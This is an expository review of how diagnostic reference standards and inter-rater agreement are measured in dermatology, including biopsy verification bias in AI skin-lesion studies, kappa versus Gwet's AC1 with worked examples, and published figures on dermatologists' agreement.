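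The doctors' own results would be even more misleading. The doctors missed ten of the 50 melanomas and correctly chose not to biopsy 790 benign lesions, but if only biopsied lesions were counted, they would appear to have caught every melanoma and recognised no benign lesions.

In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model in Classification*, Mijares, Jairath and colleagues (2025) tested DermFlow, a commercial dermatology system built on the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4, on 68 pigmented lesions from clinics in Indiana. They included only lesions with a biopsy result, so the clinicians' biopsy rate was 100% by design. DermFlow recommended a biopsy for 95.6% of the lesions and Claude Sonnet 4 for 82.4%.

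The study included only lesions that clinicians had decided to biopsy, so a program that recommended a biopsy every time would have matched the clinicians perfectly. For the same reason, the study could not show whether DermFlow would have found melanomas that clinicians missed or sent more people for needless surgery.

Of the 68 lesions, 49 were melanomas, 15 were atypical and four were benign. Mijares and colleagues acknowledge that melanoma is far rarer in screening, at 0.1–0.2%, but expect sensitivity and specificity to "remain stable" there. Both could change, however, because the lesions that doctors choose to biopsy look different from the rest, as in the invented clinic.

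The reported sensitivity of 93.9% and specificity of 89.5% also depended on a generous scoring rule. Mijares and colleagues counted a lesion as correct if any diagnosis on the system's list belonged to the right category. A system that listed one benign, one atypical and one malignant diagnosis every time would have scored 100% on both measures. DermFlow's first choice was in the right category for 47.1% of lesions, compared with 38.2% for the clinicians and 8.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 received the photographs without the patient's history.

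One remedy is to include everyone the system assesses. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* included all 1,230 lesions from the first three months of referrals that an AI system called DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. But researchers still need a diagnosis for the lesions that nobody biopsies.

For lesions that are not biopsied, studies usually rely on a doctor's opinion. In *Near‐Infrared Spectroscopy Combined With Skin Impedance for Detection of Skin Cancer*, a Swedish study of a detection device, the dermatologist's judgement alone was the reference for lesions that looked clearly benign. The nine AI studies pooled in *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions*, which covered 43,422 lesions, likewise used biopsies for suspicious lesions and clinical diagnoses for the rest.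 These clinical diagnoses have the same weakness as the labels of the unbiopsied moles in HAM10000, because no biopsy confirmed them.

Prospective studies have the same problem. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 of them. All used biopsy for suspected melanomas, but the evidence that a lesion was benign varied between biopsy, follow-up and expert consensus. Nine studies included only preselected lesions, such as those already under suspicion, and nine did not report whether the pathologists knew the dermatologist's diagnosis, which might have influenced their own.

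### Second readers, gene tests and follow-up

A second opinion makes pathologists' diagnoses more consistent with each other, but only slightly more likely to match an expert panel's. Piepkorn and colleagues simulated second opinions using the readings from the 187 US pathologists, adding a third reader whenever the first two disagreed. Agreement between the resulting diagnoses was 64.3%, up from 54.8% for single readings. The share that differed from the expert panel's diagnosis fell from 47.9% to 44.8%.

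The extra readers cut the share of overly severe diagnoses from 6.3% to 3.1% but left the share of overly mild ones at about 42%. Combining readers can correct one person's mistake, but not a tendency that most of them share. Specialist training made more difference. Single readings by general pathologists differed from the panel's diagnosis 52.8% of the time, compared with 40.5% for dermatopathologists. The dermatopathologists' rate fell to 36.7% when other dermatopathologists gave second and third opinions. However, Piepkorn and colleagues measured agreement with three experts, who could have been wrong.

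A real second opinion can draw on discussion between pathologists and on the patient's records, neither of which the simulated readers had. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a melanoma centre reviewed 121 pigment-cell growths along with the clinical findings. Their diagnosis differed from the original in 56% of cases, and they changed five diagnoses from benign mole to melanoma. Cases that reach such a centre are probably harder than average.

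At one hospital in the German study, diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. Careful routine practice may explain the difference. A second pathologist there checks every melanoma diagnosis, and the laboratory routinely uses special stains on suspicious lesions. Doctors also often examine ambiguous lesions with a microscope that images living skin and pass on their findings. However, Haggenmüller and colleagues did not test these measures separately, and the hospital may have had easier cases.

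Molecular tests add evidence that pathologists can't see under a microscope. Jeyakumar, Addo and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Next‐Generation Sequencing on Interobserver Agreement and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 32 experts to diagnose 39 difficult growths of a type that includes moles and melanomas, first without and then with a list of each growth's gene mutations. The share of votes that matched a consensus diagnosis rose from 81% to 85%. Of the votes that changed, 132 moved towards the consensus and 86 moved away from it. The nine experts who set the consensus had also seen the mutations, so some of the improvement may reflect this shared information rather than greater accuracy.

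Patient outcomes provide a separate check. Two patients in that study developed large melanoma deposits in their lymph nodes. After the experts saw the mutations, the share diagnosing melanoma rose from 72% to 91% for one patient but fell from 78% to 72% for the other. Jeyakumar and colleagues suspect that the second tumour misled some experts because it lacked a mutation they associate with melanoma.

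Spread to the lymph nodes is strong evidence that a growth was malignant, but the absence of spread is harder to interpret. None of the 15 patients with non-melanoma diagnoses and follow-up had a recurrence, but the average follow-up was only ten months, and surgery can cure an early melanoma. Follow-up is more informative for lesions that doctors left in place, because a missed cancer may eventually become apparent. Researchers can look for missed cancers in cancer registries. But even in breast screening, where AI studies are common, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that only seven of 13 studies had checked their negative results in this way.

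## How agreement between clinicians is measured

Inter-rater agreement is how often different clinicians give the same answer to the same case. The simplest measure of it is raw agreement, the number of cases on which two clinicians agree divided by the number they both read. Using this measure, Elmore and colleagues found that two pathologists put the same biopsy in the same class 55% of the time.

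When there are more than two clinicians, researchers usually average agreement over every pair. The ten dermatologists who read the scaly plaque form 45 pairs. The six who said psoriasis form 15 matching pairs and the three who said eczema form three, so raw agreement on the plaque is 18 out of 45, or 40%.

Raw agreement can be used with any set of named categories, but part of it may be due to chance. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, consider two raters who make yes-or-no decisions independently of each other. The raters will agree on about 50% of cases if each says yes to half of them, 58% if each says yes to 70%, and 82% if each says yes to 90%. Raw agreement of 80% would therefore be well above chance if each rater says yes to half the cases, but slightly below chance if each says yes to 90%.

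### Subtracting chance

Chance-corrected agreement is what remains after subtracting the agreement that guessing at the same overall rates would produce. Most measures of it share one formula:

(A − E) / (1 − E)

Chance-corrected measures of agreement take the form (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is raw agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, both as fractions. The numerator is how far the clinicians' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most by which it could have done so. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything lower. The measures differ mainly in how they estimate E.

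Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is the best-known measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It suits two clinicians who sort cases into unordered categories. To find E, the agreement expected by chance, researchers multiply the share of cases that one clinician put in each category by the share that the other put there, then add up the results. If one dermatologist diagnosed psoriasis in 60% of cases and another in 50%, they would both diagnose it by chance in 30%.

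Gwet's AC1 suits the same kind of data, and also works with more than two raters. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, reasoned that raters guess on only some cases, and that they can agree by chance only on those. The ratings don't show which were guesses, so Gwet estimated the share of guesses from how evenly the raters used the categories, taking a more even split to mean more guessing. With two categories, if p is the average share of cases that the raters put in one of them, chance agreement is E = 2p(1 − p). With q categories, E is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the categories, divided by q − 1.

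### Two sets of 100 answers

Suppose two doctors mark 100 AI answers as acceptable or not. The table shows two possible outcomes, one in which they accept about half the answers and one in which they accept nearly all.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors accept | 45 | 90 |
| Only doctor A accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only doctor B accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both doctors reject | 45 | 0 |
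| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the lopsided set, each doctor accepted 95 of the 100 answers and rejected five, but they never rejected the same one. They therefore agreed on 90 answers. Two doctors who each accepted 95 answers at random would agree on 90.5 on average, so kappa is just below zero. The table gives no evidence that the two doctors could recognise a bad answer in the same way.

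Kappa depends heavily on a few answers here. If the doctors had agreed on one of their five rejections, kappa would have been 0.16, and if they had agreed on three, it would have been 0.58. AC1 would have changed much less, from 0.89 to 0.91 and 0.96 respectively. If both doctors had accepted all 100 answers, kappa would have been undefined, because E would be 1 and the denominator would be zero. AC1 can still be calculated in that case (*ragR*, 2026).

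*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted a set of rubrics for marking AI health advice to Japanese medical practice. Two physicians independently reviewed each criterion and either approved it or asked for a change. Their raw agreement was 93.7%, but Cohen's kappa was close to zero.

A specialist had already checked and revised the criteria, so the two reviewers found little to object to. They marked "no issue" 1,978 times out of 2,046. Of the 1,020 criteria that both had reviewed, 65 had a flag from at least one of them. There were only 68 flags in all, so at most three criteria had flags from both reviewers. If they had placed their flags at random, they would have flagged about one criterion in common. On these counts, AC1 would be roughly 0.93.

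Hisada and colleagues interpret the high raw agreement as a sign that the criteria were good, not as a measure of the reviewers' reliability. Even the conclusion about the criteria needs some caution, because only one physician flagged a problem in nearly all the flagged criteria, so either the flag was unnecessary or the other physician missed something. When the physicians judged whether an AI answer met each criterion, they agreed less often (75.6%), but kappa was higher, at 0.51, because they marked criteria as "met" and "not met" about equally often.

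### Which measure to trust

Gwet argues that kappa can change a great deal even when the raters' skill does not. If two doctors each judge 95% of good answers and 95% of bad answers correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of answers regardless of how many are bad. By Gwet's equations, their kappa would be 0.81 if half the answers were bad, 0.45 if 5% were, and 0.14 if 1% were.

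But the fall in kappa also reflects a real drop in how reliable the doctors' rejections are. If only five answers in 100 are bad, each doctor will correctly reject about five and wrongly reject about five of the other 95, so about half of each doctor's rejections will be mistakes. For anyone planning to use those rejections as a reference standard, a kappa of 0.45 is a better warning than an AC1 of 0.89.

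Vach and Gerke also object that AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), which, when two raters use the categories at the same rates, is the probability that they would disagree if they rated independently. As a result, AC1 rises in lopsided sets, where agreement by luck is most likely. Two doctors who each accepted 95% of answers at random would have an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than that of the doctors in our lopsided set. In Vach and Gerke's own example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and disagree as often as those rates allow, yet their AC1 is 0.76 and their kappa is −0.11.

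Gwet tested kappa and AC1 by simulating raters who sometimes guessed. When 95% of cases belonged to one category and each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa underestimated the "true" agreement by 32% to 39%, and AC1 by less than 1%. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet calculated the true value from the same model of guessing that AC1 is based on, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it.

Researchers still disagree about which measure to use. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 once more than 60% of cases fall into one category. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, report that experts disagree about which estimates of chance agreement are legitimate. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, argue that the measures suit different questions. They advise researchers to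 choose a main measure before seeing the results, then report it alongside raw agreement, how often the raters used each label, and at least one alternative measure.

Researchers can avoid much of the argument by reporting agreement separately for each category, as Menzner and Leidner also suggest. Agreement on acceptable answers is twice the number that both doctors accepted, divided by the two doctors' total acceptances. In the lopsided set, this is 180 out of 190, or 95%. The same calculation for rejections gives 0 out of 10. Agreement on rejections matters most when the purpose is to catch rare but dangerous answers, and it can't be seen in raw agreement or AC1.

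### Ordered grades and larger panels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. That makes little sense for ordered grades, such as the five classes that run from an ordinary mole to a thicker melanoma. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. If two clinicians choose grades i and j on a scale with q grades, the usual quadratic weight is:

w = 1 − ((i − j) / (q − 1))²

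To find A, researchers multiply the share of cases with each combination of grades by that combination's weight, then add up the results. They find E the same way, using the shares expected by chance. With quadratic weights on a five-grade scale, clinicians get a credit of 0.94 if they are one grade apart, 0.75 if they are two apart, and zero if they are at opposite ends. Linear weights leave out the square and are stricter, with credits of 0.75 and 0.50 for one and two grades apart. Quadratic weights may be too generous when a one-grade difference changes the treatment, as it does between a moderately abnormal mole and a non-invasive melanoma.

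For three or more raters and unordered categories, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. It compares A, the average agreement over all pairs of raters, with E, the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. Suppose pairs of dermatologists agree on an average of 55% of the cases in a test set, and 50% of all their diagnoses are psoriasis, 30% eczema and 20% tinea. E is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.55 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 0.27. Every case must have the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different cases.

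Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers using Krippendorff's alpha choose how to measure the distance between two answers. For named diagnoses, any mismatch can count as 1, while for grades they can use the squared difference. They can calculate alpha even when some readings are missing or the number of readers varies from case to case. When every reading is present and the categories are unordered, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, so lopsided data affects both in the same way. Both are about −0.05 for our lopsided set.

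A study may need more than one of these measures. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to mark AI answers and rate each question as easy, medium or hard. Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs of physicians, was 0.61 for the marks, and alpha with squared distances was 0.21 for the difficulty ratings.

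### Scores and ranked lists

If doctors give each answer a score, for example out of ten, researchers can use the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. In one common version:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between doctors + remaining variance)

The variance between doctors is large if some of them consistently mark more harshly than others. Suppose the variance between answers is 4, the variance between doctors is 1, and the remaining variance is 3. The ICC is then 4/8, or 0.50. If researchers care only whether doctors put the answers in the same order, they can leave out the variance between doctors, and the ICC rises to 4/7, or 0.57. If they plan to use the average score from three doctors, the last two variances are each divided by three, and the ICC becomes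 0.75.

All three values describe the same scores. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, list four choices that determine which version is appropriate. Researchers must say whether the same raters scored everything, whether those raters represent a larger group, whether the result applies to one rater or an average, and whether absolute scores or only consistency matters. Geijer and colleagues warn that readers cannot understand the result without these details. They also advise against using an ordinary correlation instead, because it can be perfect even when two doctors never agree, as when one always scores two points below the other.

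Like kappa, the ICC depends on the cases as well as the raters. If all the answers are of similar quality, the variance between them is small and the ICC will be low, even if the doctors' scores are close together.

Dermatologists often give a differential diagnosis, and average overlap measures how similar two such ranked lists are. Researchers compare the first choices, then the top two, and so on. At each depth, they divide the number of shared conditions by the depth, then average the results. Suppose one dermatologist lists psoriasis, eczema and tinea, and another lists eczema, psoriasis and tinea. Their overlaps are 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.67. If the second dermatologist had listed psoriasis, tinea and eczema, the overlaps would have been 1, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.83. Average overlap thus gives more weight to the top of the list. It does not correct for agreement by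 chance, so dermatologists who listed the same three common conditions in the same order for every patient would get a perfect score.

### Verbal labels

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. The most popular scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappa values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They thought the divisions were a useful guide but acknowledged that they were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out.

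The choice of measure can change the label given to the same ratings. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke say that researchers should not apply the scale to AC1, because its values tend to be higher than kappa's, but some still do. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test set for AI models that interpret video, uses AC1 because most of the marks were "acceptable", and then applies the scale to call the agreement "substantial to near-perfect".

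The labels also don't reflect the consequences of disagreement. Geijer and colleagues note that the same level of agreement can be sufficient in one setting but not in another. A kappa of 0.7 might be good enough for sorting rashes into broad groups but worrying for deciding which patients need a biopsy.

### Finer categories and shared mistakes

Raw agreement also depends on how finely a study divides the diagnoses, even if the clinicians' opinions stay the same. The ten dermatologists' agreement on the plaque was 40%. If the study combined psoriasis and eczema as "inflammatory disease", nine of the ten would be in the same category, and agreement would rise to 80%. If it split psoriasis into two subtypes and the six dermatologists who chose psoriasis divided evenly between them, agreement would fall to 20%.

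Kappa can rise or fall as categories become finer, because finer categories also reduce chance agreement. A kappa from a study with 26 conditions is therefore not directly comparable with one from a study that used SCIN's 370. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to cases where raters may choose several categories or where the categories form a hierarchy.

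None of these measures shows whether the clinicians were right. If the plaque turned out to be fungal, raw agreement with the combined category would still be 80%. An AI system that also diagnosed psoriasis would have made a shared error, a mistake that both it and the reference clinician make on the same case.

Correcting for chance does not remove this problem, because clinicians who make the same mistake for the same reason are not agreeing by chance. Gwet derived AC1 by assuming that raters who are not guessing are correct, so if both raters confidently make the same mistake, it counts as true agreement.

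### What a study should report

The most useful thing a study can publish is its raw table of answers. For two clinicians, the table shows how often they gave each combination of answers. For a larger panel, it lists each clinician's answer to each case. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer and see at once if the clinicians never agreed on a rejection. A study should also report the number of clinicians, how many of them read each case, and the full list of categories, including any that the researchers merged afterwards.

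A study should also report an interval showing how much the result might vary with a different sample of cases. For the balanced set, the standard formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of 0.68 to 0.92, which is wide even with 100 answers. For the lopsided set, it gives −0.09 to −0.02, which is much too narrow, since a single shared rejection would have raised kappa to 0.16. The usual alternative, repeatedly drawing new samples from the same 100 answers, would not help here because none of those samples could contain an answer that both doctors rejected.

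Confidence intervals for agreement usually account only for uncertainty from the choice of cases. Gwet's formulas, for example, apply only to the raters in the study. If two doctors mark 1,000 answers, the interval will be narrow, but it will be of little use in predicting whether a third doctor would agree with them.

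## How much dermatologists agree with each other

How often dermatologists agree depends heavily on whether they are naming a disease, describing it, grading it or deciding what to do about it. It also depends on which cases and dermatologists the researchers chose.

### Naming the disease from photographs

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, started with 2,500 cases that clinics around San Francisco had sent to Stanford dermatologists for electronic advice. Three other US dermatologists then independently diagnosed each case from up to six photographs, the patient's basic details and a structured medical history. The researchers matched these diagnoses to a list of 419 conditions.

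In the published breakdown, all three dermatologists agreed on 895 of 1,986 cases (45%), two of the three agreed on 487 (25%), and all three differed on 604 (30%). Raw agreement between pairs of dermatologists averaged about 53%. The researchers had left out many eczema cases to make room for rarer conditions, so agreement may differ in an ordinary caseload.

The Stanford dermatologist who originally handled each case had also diagnosed it. The panel's first choice was among that dermatologist's top three diagnoses in 79% of the cases photographed by clinicians and 87% of those photographed by patients. This is an easier test than matching first choices, because any of the Stanford dermatologist's three diagnoses could count as a match.

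When the panel was unanimous, the Stanford dermatologist's list included the panel's first choice in 92% of the clinicians' cases and 95% of the patients' cases. When all three panel members differed, the figures fell to 62% and 73%. The panel's disagreements therefore can't all have been careless mistakes by individual members, since a fourth dermatologist had trouble with the same cases.

Brand, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026), in *Human expertise or artificial intelligence*, showed 20 photographs of nail disease to 17 dermatologists. Microscopy, fungal culture or a tissue sample had confirmed every diagnosis. Agreement on the first diagnosis, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.51 among all the dermatologists, 0.46 among residents (doctors still training in dermatology) and 0.80 among nail experts.

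For these figures, Brand and colleagues counted two dermatologists as agreeing on a case if both were right or both were wrong, even if their diagnoses differed. If one mistook a nail tumour for a fungal infection and the other mistook it for psoriasis, they counted as agreeing.

We can still narrow down how often the dermatologists gave the same diagnosis. The share of correct answers and the AC1 together determine how often two dermatologists were both right or both wrong. We calculated the last two columns of the table from these two figures.

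| Group | First diagnosis correct | AC1 | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents (6) | 58% | 0.46 | 44% | 28% |
| Board-certified dermatologists (6) | 71% | 0.64 | 60% | 19% |
| Nail experts (5) | 85% | 0.80 | 78% | 8% |
| All 17 | 71% | 0.51 | 56% | 15% |

Agreement on the diagnosis was between 56% and 71% for the whole group, 44% and 72% for residents, and 78% and 85% for nail experts. The lower figure in each range counts only pairs of dermatologists who were both right, and so gave the same diagnosis. The upper figure also includes pairs who were both wrong, who may or may not have given the same diagnosis. All of these numbers are rough because there were only 20 photographs, and the 95% interval for the overall AC1 runs from 0.27 to 0.75.

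This kind of agreement can be misleading. In the same study, four general-purpose AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) agreed with each other more than the dermatologists did (AC1 of 0.63 versus 0.51), but their first diagnosis was right only 25% of the time. By the same calculation, a pair of models were both wrong on about 63% of the photographs.

*Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy* (Signer, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) also used AC1 to measure agreement among 15 dermatologists, who diagnosed hair and scalp conditions from magnified images with no patient history. AC1 for the first diagnosis was 0.41 overall, 0.47 for residents, 0.35 for board-certified dermatologists and 0.56 for hair specialists.

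### When one dermatologist has seen the patient

*Diagnostic accuracy of teledermatology for skin diseases* (Martyin, Meznerics and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 155 studies that compared one dermatologist's remote diagnosis with another's in-person diagnosis or, in some studies, with a biopsy. The two matched in 76% of cases.

Two doctors seem to disagree about roughly one patient in six even when both examine the patient in person, so the photographs can't be blamed for all of the other 24%. Two dermatologists agreed 85% of the time when both examined the patient in person and 75% of the time when both worked remotely. The in-person figure comes from only 424 assessments, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. *Diagnostic reliability in teledermatology* (Bourkas, Barone and colleagues, 2023), an earlier review of 44 studies, found similar rates of 82% in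 person and 76% remotely, although some of its in-person doctors were not dermatologists.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. In the studies that Bourkas and colleagues pooled, agreement between remote and in-person diagnoses ranged from 14% to 98%. Agreement can also vary widely within one clinic. In *Concordance and Accuracy of Teledermatology Using Mobile Phones in the Outpatient Clinic*, three remote dermatologists matched the same in-person dermatologist on 57%, 60% and 87% of diagnoses. Had the study included only one of the three, it could have reported mediocre or excellent agreement, depending on which one took part.

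The agreement rate also depends on what counts as a match. *Factors Contributing to Diagnostic Discordance Between Store-and-Forward Teledermatology Consultations and In-Person Visits* describes 99 patients who had both kinds of consultation. The first diagnoses matched for 77% of them, and for another 16% the two lists of possible diagnoses overlapped. Researchers could report these results as either 77% or 93% agreement.

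Dermatologists seem to know that a photograph gives them less information than seeing the patient. In *Teledermatology*, Pak, Harden and colleagues had the same dermatologists assess patients remotely and then in person. The dermatologists rated their certainty at 7 out of 10 for the remote diagnosis and 9 out of 10 for the in-person one, and they were less certain remotely in every category of skin disease.

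### Describing what is visible

One might expect dermatologists to agree more readily about what they can see than about what it means. The evidence for this is mixed.

For *DermaVQA-DAS* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), two dermatologists wrote multiple-choice questions about features such as the site, size, colour and texture of a skin problem. Three medical annotators then answered them for photographs and messages that patients had sent. On 21 cases used to check agreement, the annotators' answers matched 93% of the time.

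Most of that agreement came from spaces on the form that the annotators left blank. The form has room for up to six affected sites, and many patients had only one. Yim and colleagues therefore also calculated an F1 score, which gives no credit for shared blanks, much like the agreement on rejections in our lopsided set of AI answers. The F1 score was 0.51.

Yim and colleagues also report that at least two of the three annotators chose the same answer for 88% of the detailed labels. This threshold is easy to meet, because at least two of three people answering a yes-or-no question will always agree, even if they are all guessing.

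Agreement also falls when a photograph shows several types of lesion. In *Challenges in clinical diagnosis of Clade I Mpox*, respondents classified the lesions in photographs of people with mpox, an infection that causes a blistering rash. They agreed 78% of the time (kappa 0.67) when a photograph showed one type of lesion, but chose exactly the same set only 29% of the time (kappa 0.15) when it showed several. For these photographs, counting partial matches raised agreement to 73%.

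Some features are harder to judge than others. In *Dermatological changes in a prospective cohort of acutely ill, hospitalised Malawian children*, three dermatologists scored several kinds of skin change. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46 for blisters, raw areas and peeling, but 0.05 for a fish-scale pattern of dryness. It was 0.25 for the total score.

### Grading severity and choosing treatment

In *Reliability of Hamilton-Norwood Classification*, 16 residents and seven dermatologists graded male-pattern hair loss on a standard scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.63 for the residents and 0.68 for the dermatologists, so about a third of the variation in grades did not come from real differences in hair loss.

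Grading some diseases from a photograph may not be much less reliable than grading them in person. *Teledermatology reliable for AD and psoriasis* (Koehn, 2025) reports on an Australian review of 16 papers covering 927 patients, which found remote assessments of eczema and psoriasis about as reliable as in-person ones, although reliability varied with the condition.

Fewer studies have looked at whether dermatologists agree on what to do next, which is often what matters most to the patient. *Teledermatology*, a survey of systematic reviews, cites one in which remote and in-person treatment plans agreed in 80% of cases on average, close to the rates for diagnosis. But doctors can agree on the diagnosis and not the treatment, or the reverse.

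To measure whether dermatologists agree about biopsies, researchers need to know which patients each one chose, but sometimes only the biopsy rates are compared. *Diagnostic Accuracy, Implementation Barriers, and Equity Implications of Teledermatology* reports biopsy rates of 38.7% for remote care and 50.7% for in-person care, a difference that was not statistically significant, and calls the decisions comparable. Yet two dermatologists could see the same 100 patients and choose 39 and 51 of them for biopsy without choosing any of the same patients.

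### Asking the same dermatologist again

Dermatologists disagree with each other partly because individual dermatologists are inconsistent. Cazzaniga, De Ponti and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement on classification of clinical photographs of pigmentary lesions*, tested six young dermatologists who had just taken an online course on pigmented lesions. They classified 45 photographs from users of a phone app as highly suspicious, suspicious, not suspicious or impossible to assess. A month later, they classified the same photographs again in a different order.

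The dermatologists gave the same answer in both rounds 159 times out of 270 (59%), with an overall kappa of 0.42. The most consistent dermatologist repeated 32 of 45 answers (kappa 0.59), and the least consistent repeated 17 (kappa 0.12). Agreement between different dermatologists was lower than the overall agreement between rounds, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 in the first round and 0.24 in the second.

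The inconsistency doesn't show in the totals. The group called a photograph impossible to assess 100 times in each round, and not suspicious 75 times in the first round and 74 times in the second.

The individual changes were also less serious than the kappa suggests. Of the 111 changed answers, 84 moved into or out of "impossible to assess", and only ten switched directly between "not suspicious" and one of the two suspicious grades. Much of the inconsistency was about whether the photograph was good enough to judge, and the dermatologists had very different standards. In the first round, one rejected eight photographs and another rejected 22. Three experienced dermatologists who had earlier classified the same set by consensus had rejected only five.

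Other repeat tests have given similar or more variable results. The three dermatologists who scored the Malawian children agreed with their own earlier scores (kappas of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.58) much more closely than with one another (0.25). *Actinic keratosis metrics*, a review, describes a study in which raters twice counted actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sun damage, on the face and forearms. The intraclass correlation between their two counts ranged from 0.30 to 0.93. The US pathologists who reread biopsy slides were also inconsistent, changing their classification about a third of the time.

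### What raises and lowers agreement

Experience helped most clearly in the nail study, and much of the difference seems to come from the rarer diseases. Residents did well on common conditions such as fungal infection and psoriasis but struggled with rare tumours that more experienced dermatologists recognised. In the trichoscopy study, by contrast, board-certified dermatologists had a lower AC1 than residents for the first diagnosis, and only the hair specialists did better than the residents. This could be chance, since the groups were small, but general experience may also matter less than experience with the particular disease.

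An AC1 calculated from whether each answer was correct also tends to rise with accuracy. If the nail experts had each been right 85% of the time and made mistakes at random, their AC1 would have been about 0.66. The same calculation for the residents gives 0.05. Much of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from the experts' greater accuracy, even if they were no more likely than the residents to find the same cases hard.

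The two large reviews differ on whether photographer training and camera type affect agreement between remote and in-person doctors. Bourkas and colleagues found 76% agreement when the photographers had been trained and 62% when they had not. They also found higher agreement with digital cameras (72%) than with smartphones and tablets (60%). Martyin and colleagues found no significant effect of either training or equipment.

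The choice of in-person doctor may explain part of the conflict. Martyin and colleagues included only studies in which both the remote and in-person doctors were dermatologists or dermatology residents, whereas Bourkas and colleagues also included other doctors. Remote dermatologists agreed with in-person dermatologists 71% of the time but with non-specialists only 44% of the time. If the studies with untrained photographers also used more non-specialists, training photographers would look more useful than it was.

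On the Stanford cases, the dermatologists matched the panel more often on photographs taken by patients than on those taken by clinicians. Rikhye and colleagues attribute this to a different mix of conditions. But when they resampled both sets to have the same mix, the gap grew from about nine percentage points to 12, so something else must be involved.

A dermatoscope can capture information that an ordinary camera misses. In the skin cancer studies that Martyin and colleagues pooled, agreement was 80% with dermatoscope images and 67% without. For moles and melanomas alone, dermatoscope images made almost no difference to agreement.

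More information about the patient should help clinicians agree, but few studies have tested this directly. The clearest test comes from rheumatology. In *Does the Clinical Context Improve the Reliability of Rheumatologists Grading Digital Ulcers*, 51 clinicians graded photographs of finger sores, about half of them with details of the case and half without. When they regraded some images, the weighted kappa between their first and second grades was 0.71 with the details and 0.64 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

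These studies don't show whether dermatologists agree less about darker skin. The DDI dermatologists missed more cancers in patients with the darkest skin, but that measures accuracy, not agreement. Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and whether the Stanford dermatologist matched the panel, but only 63 of the 1,480 patients with a recorded skin type were in the two darkest groups. Only 13 of the 44 studies that Bourkas and colleagues reviewed reported skin type, ethnicity or race. Agreement on the Malawian children was poor, but the dermatologists did not score a group with lighter skin for comparison.

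In Cazzaniga and colleagues' study of pigmented lesions, combining the answers "suspicious" and "highly suspicious" raised kappa between dermatologists only modestly, from 0.29 to 0.33. The dermatologists agreed more on highly suspicious lesions (kappa 0.48) than on photographs that were impossible to assess (0.19).

### Choosing the raters who agree

Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing whose answers to keep. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-powered acne grading system* kept three of its seven dermatologists, those whose weighted kappa with the others was highest on average across 40 photographs. To make the grades more consistent, the researchers had already tied each point on their eight-point scale to a treatment, from none to isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug.

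A hypothetical example shows the effect this kind of selection can have. Suppose four of seven dermatologists tend to grade acne strictly and the other three leniently. Any two from the same group have a kappa of 0.8, and any two from different groups have a kappa of 0.5. The average over all 21 pairs is 0.63. Each strict dermatologist averages 0.65 with the other six, and each lenient one averages 0.60, so the three with the highest averages are all strict graders.

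After this selection, the researchers could report a kappa of 0.8 even though no dermatologist had changed their mind about any photograph. The labels no longer include the lenient view, only because fewer dermatologists held it. If the lenient dermatologists were right about which patients needed stronger drugs, the selected group's labels would be worse than the full group's.

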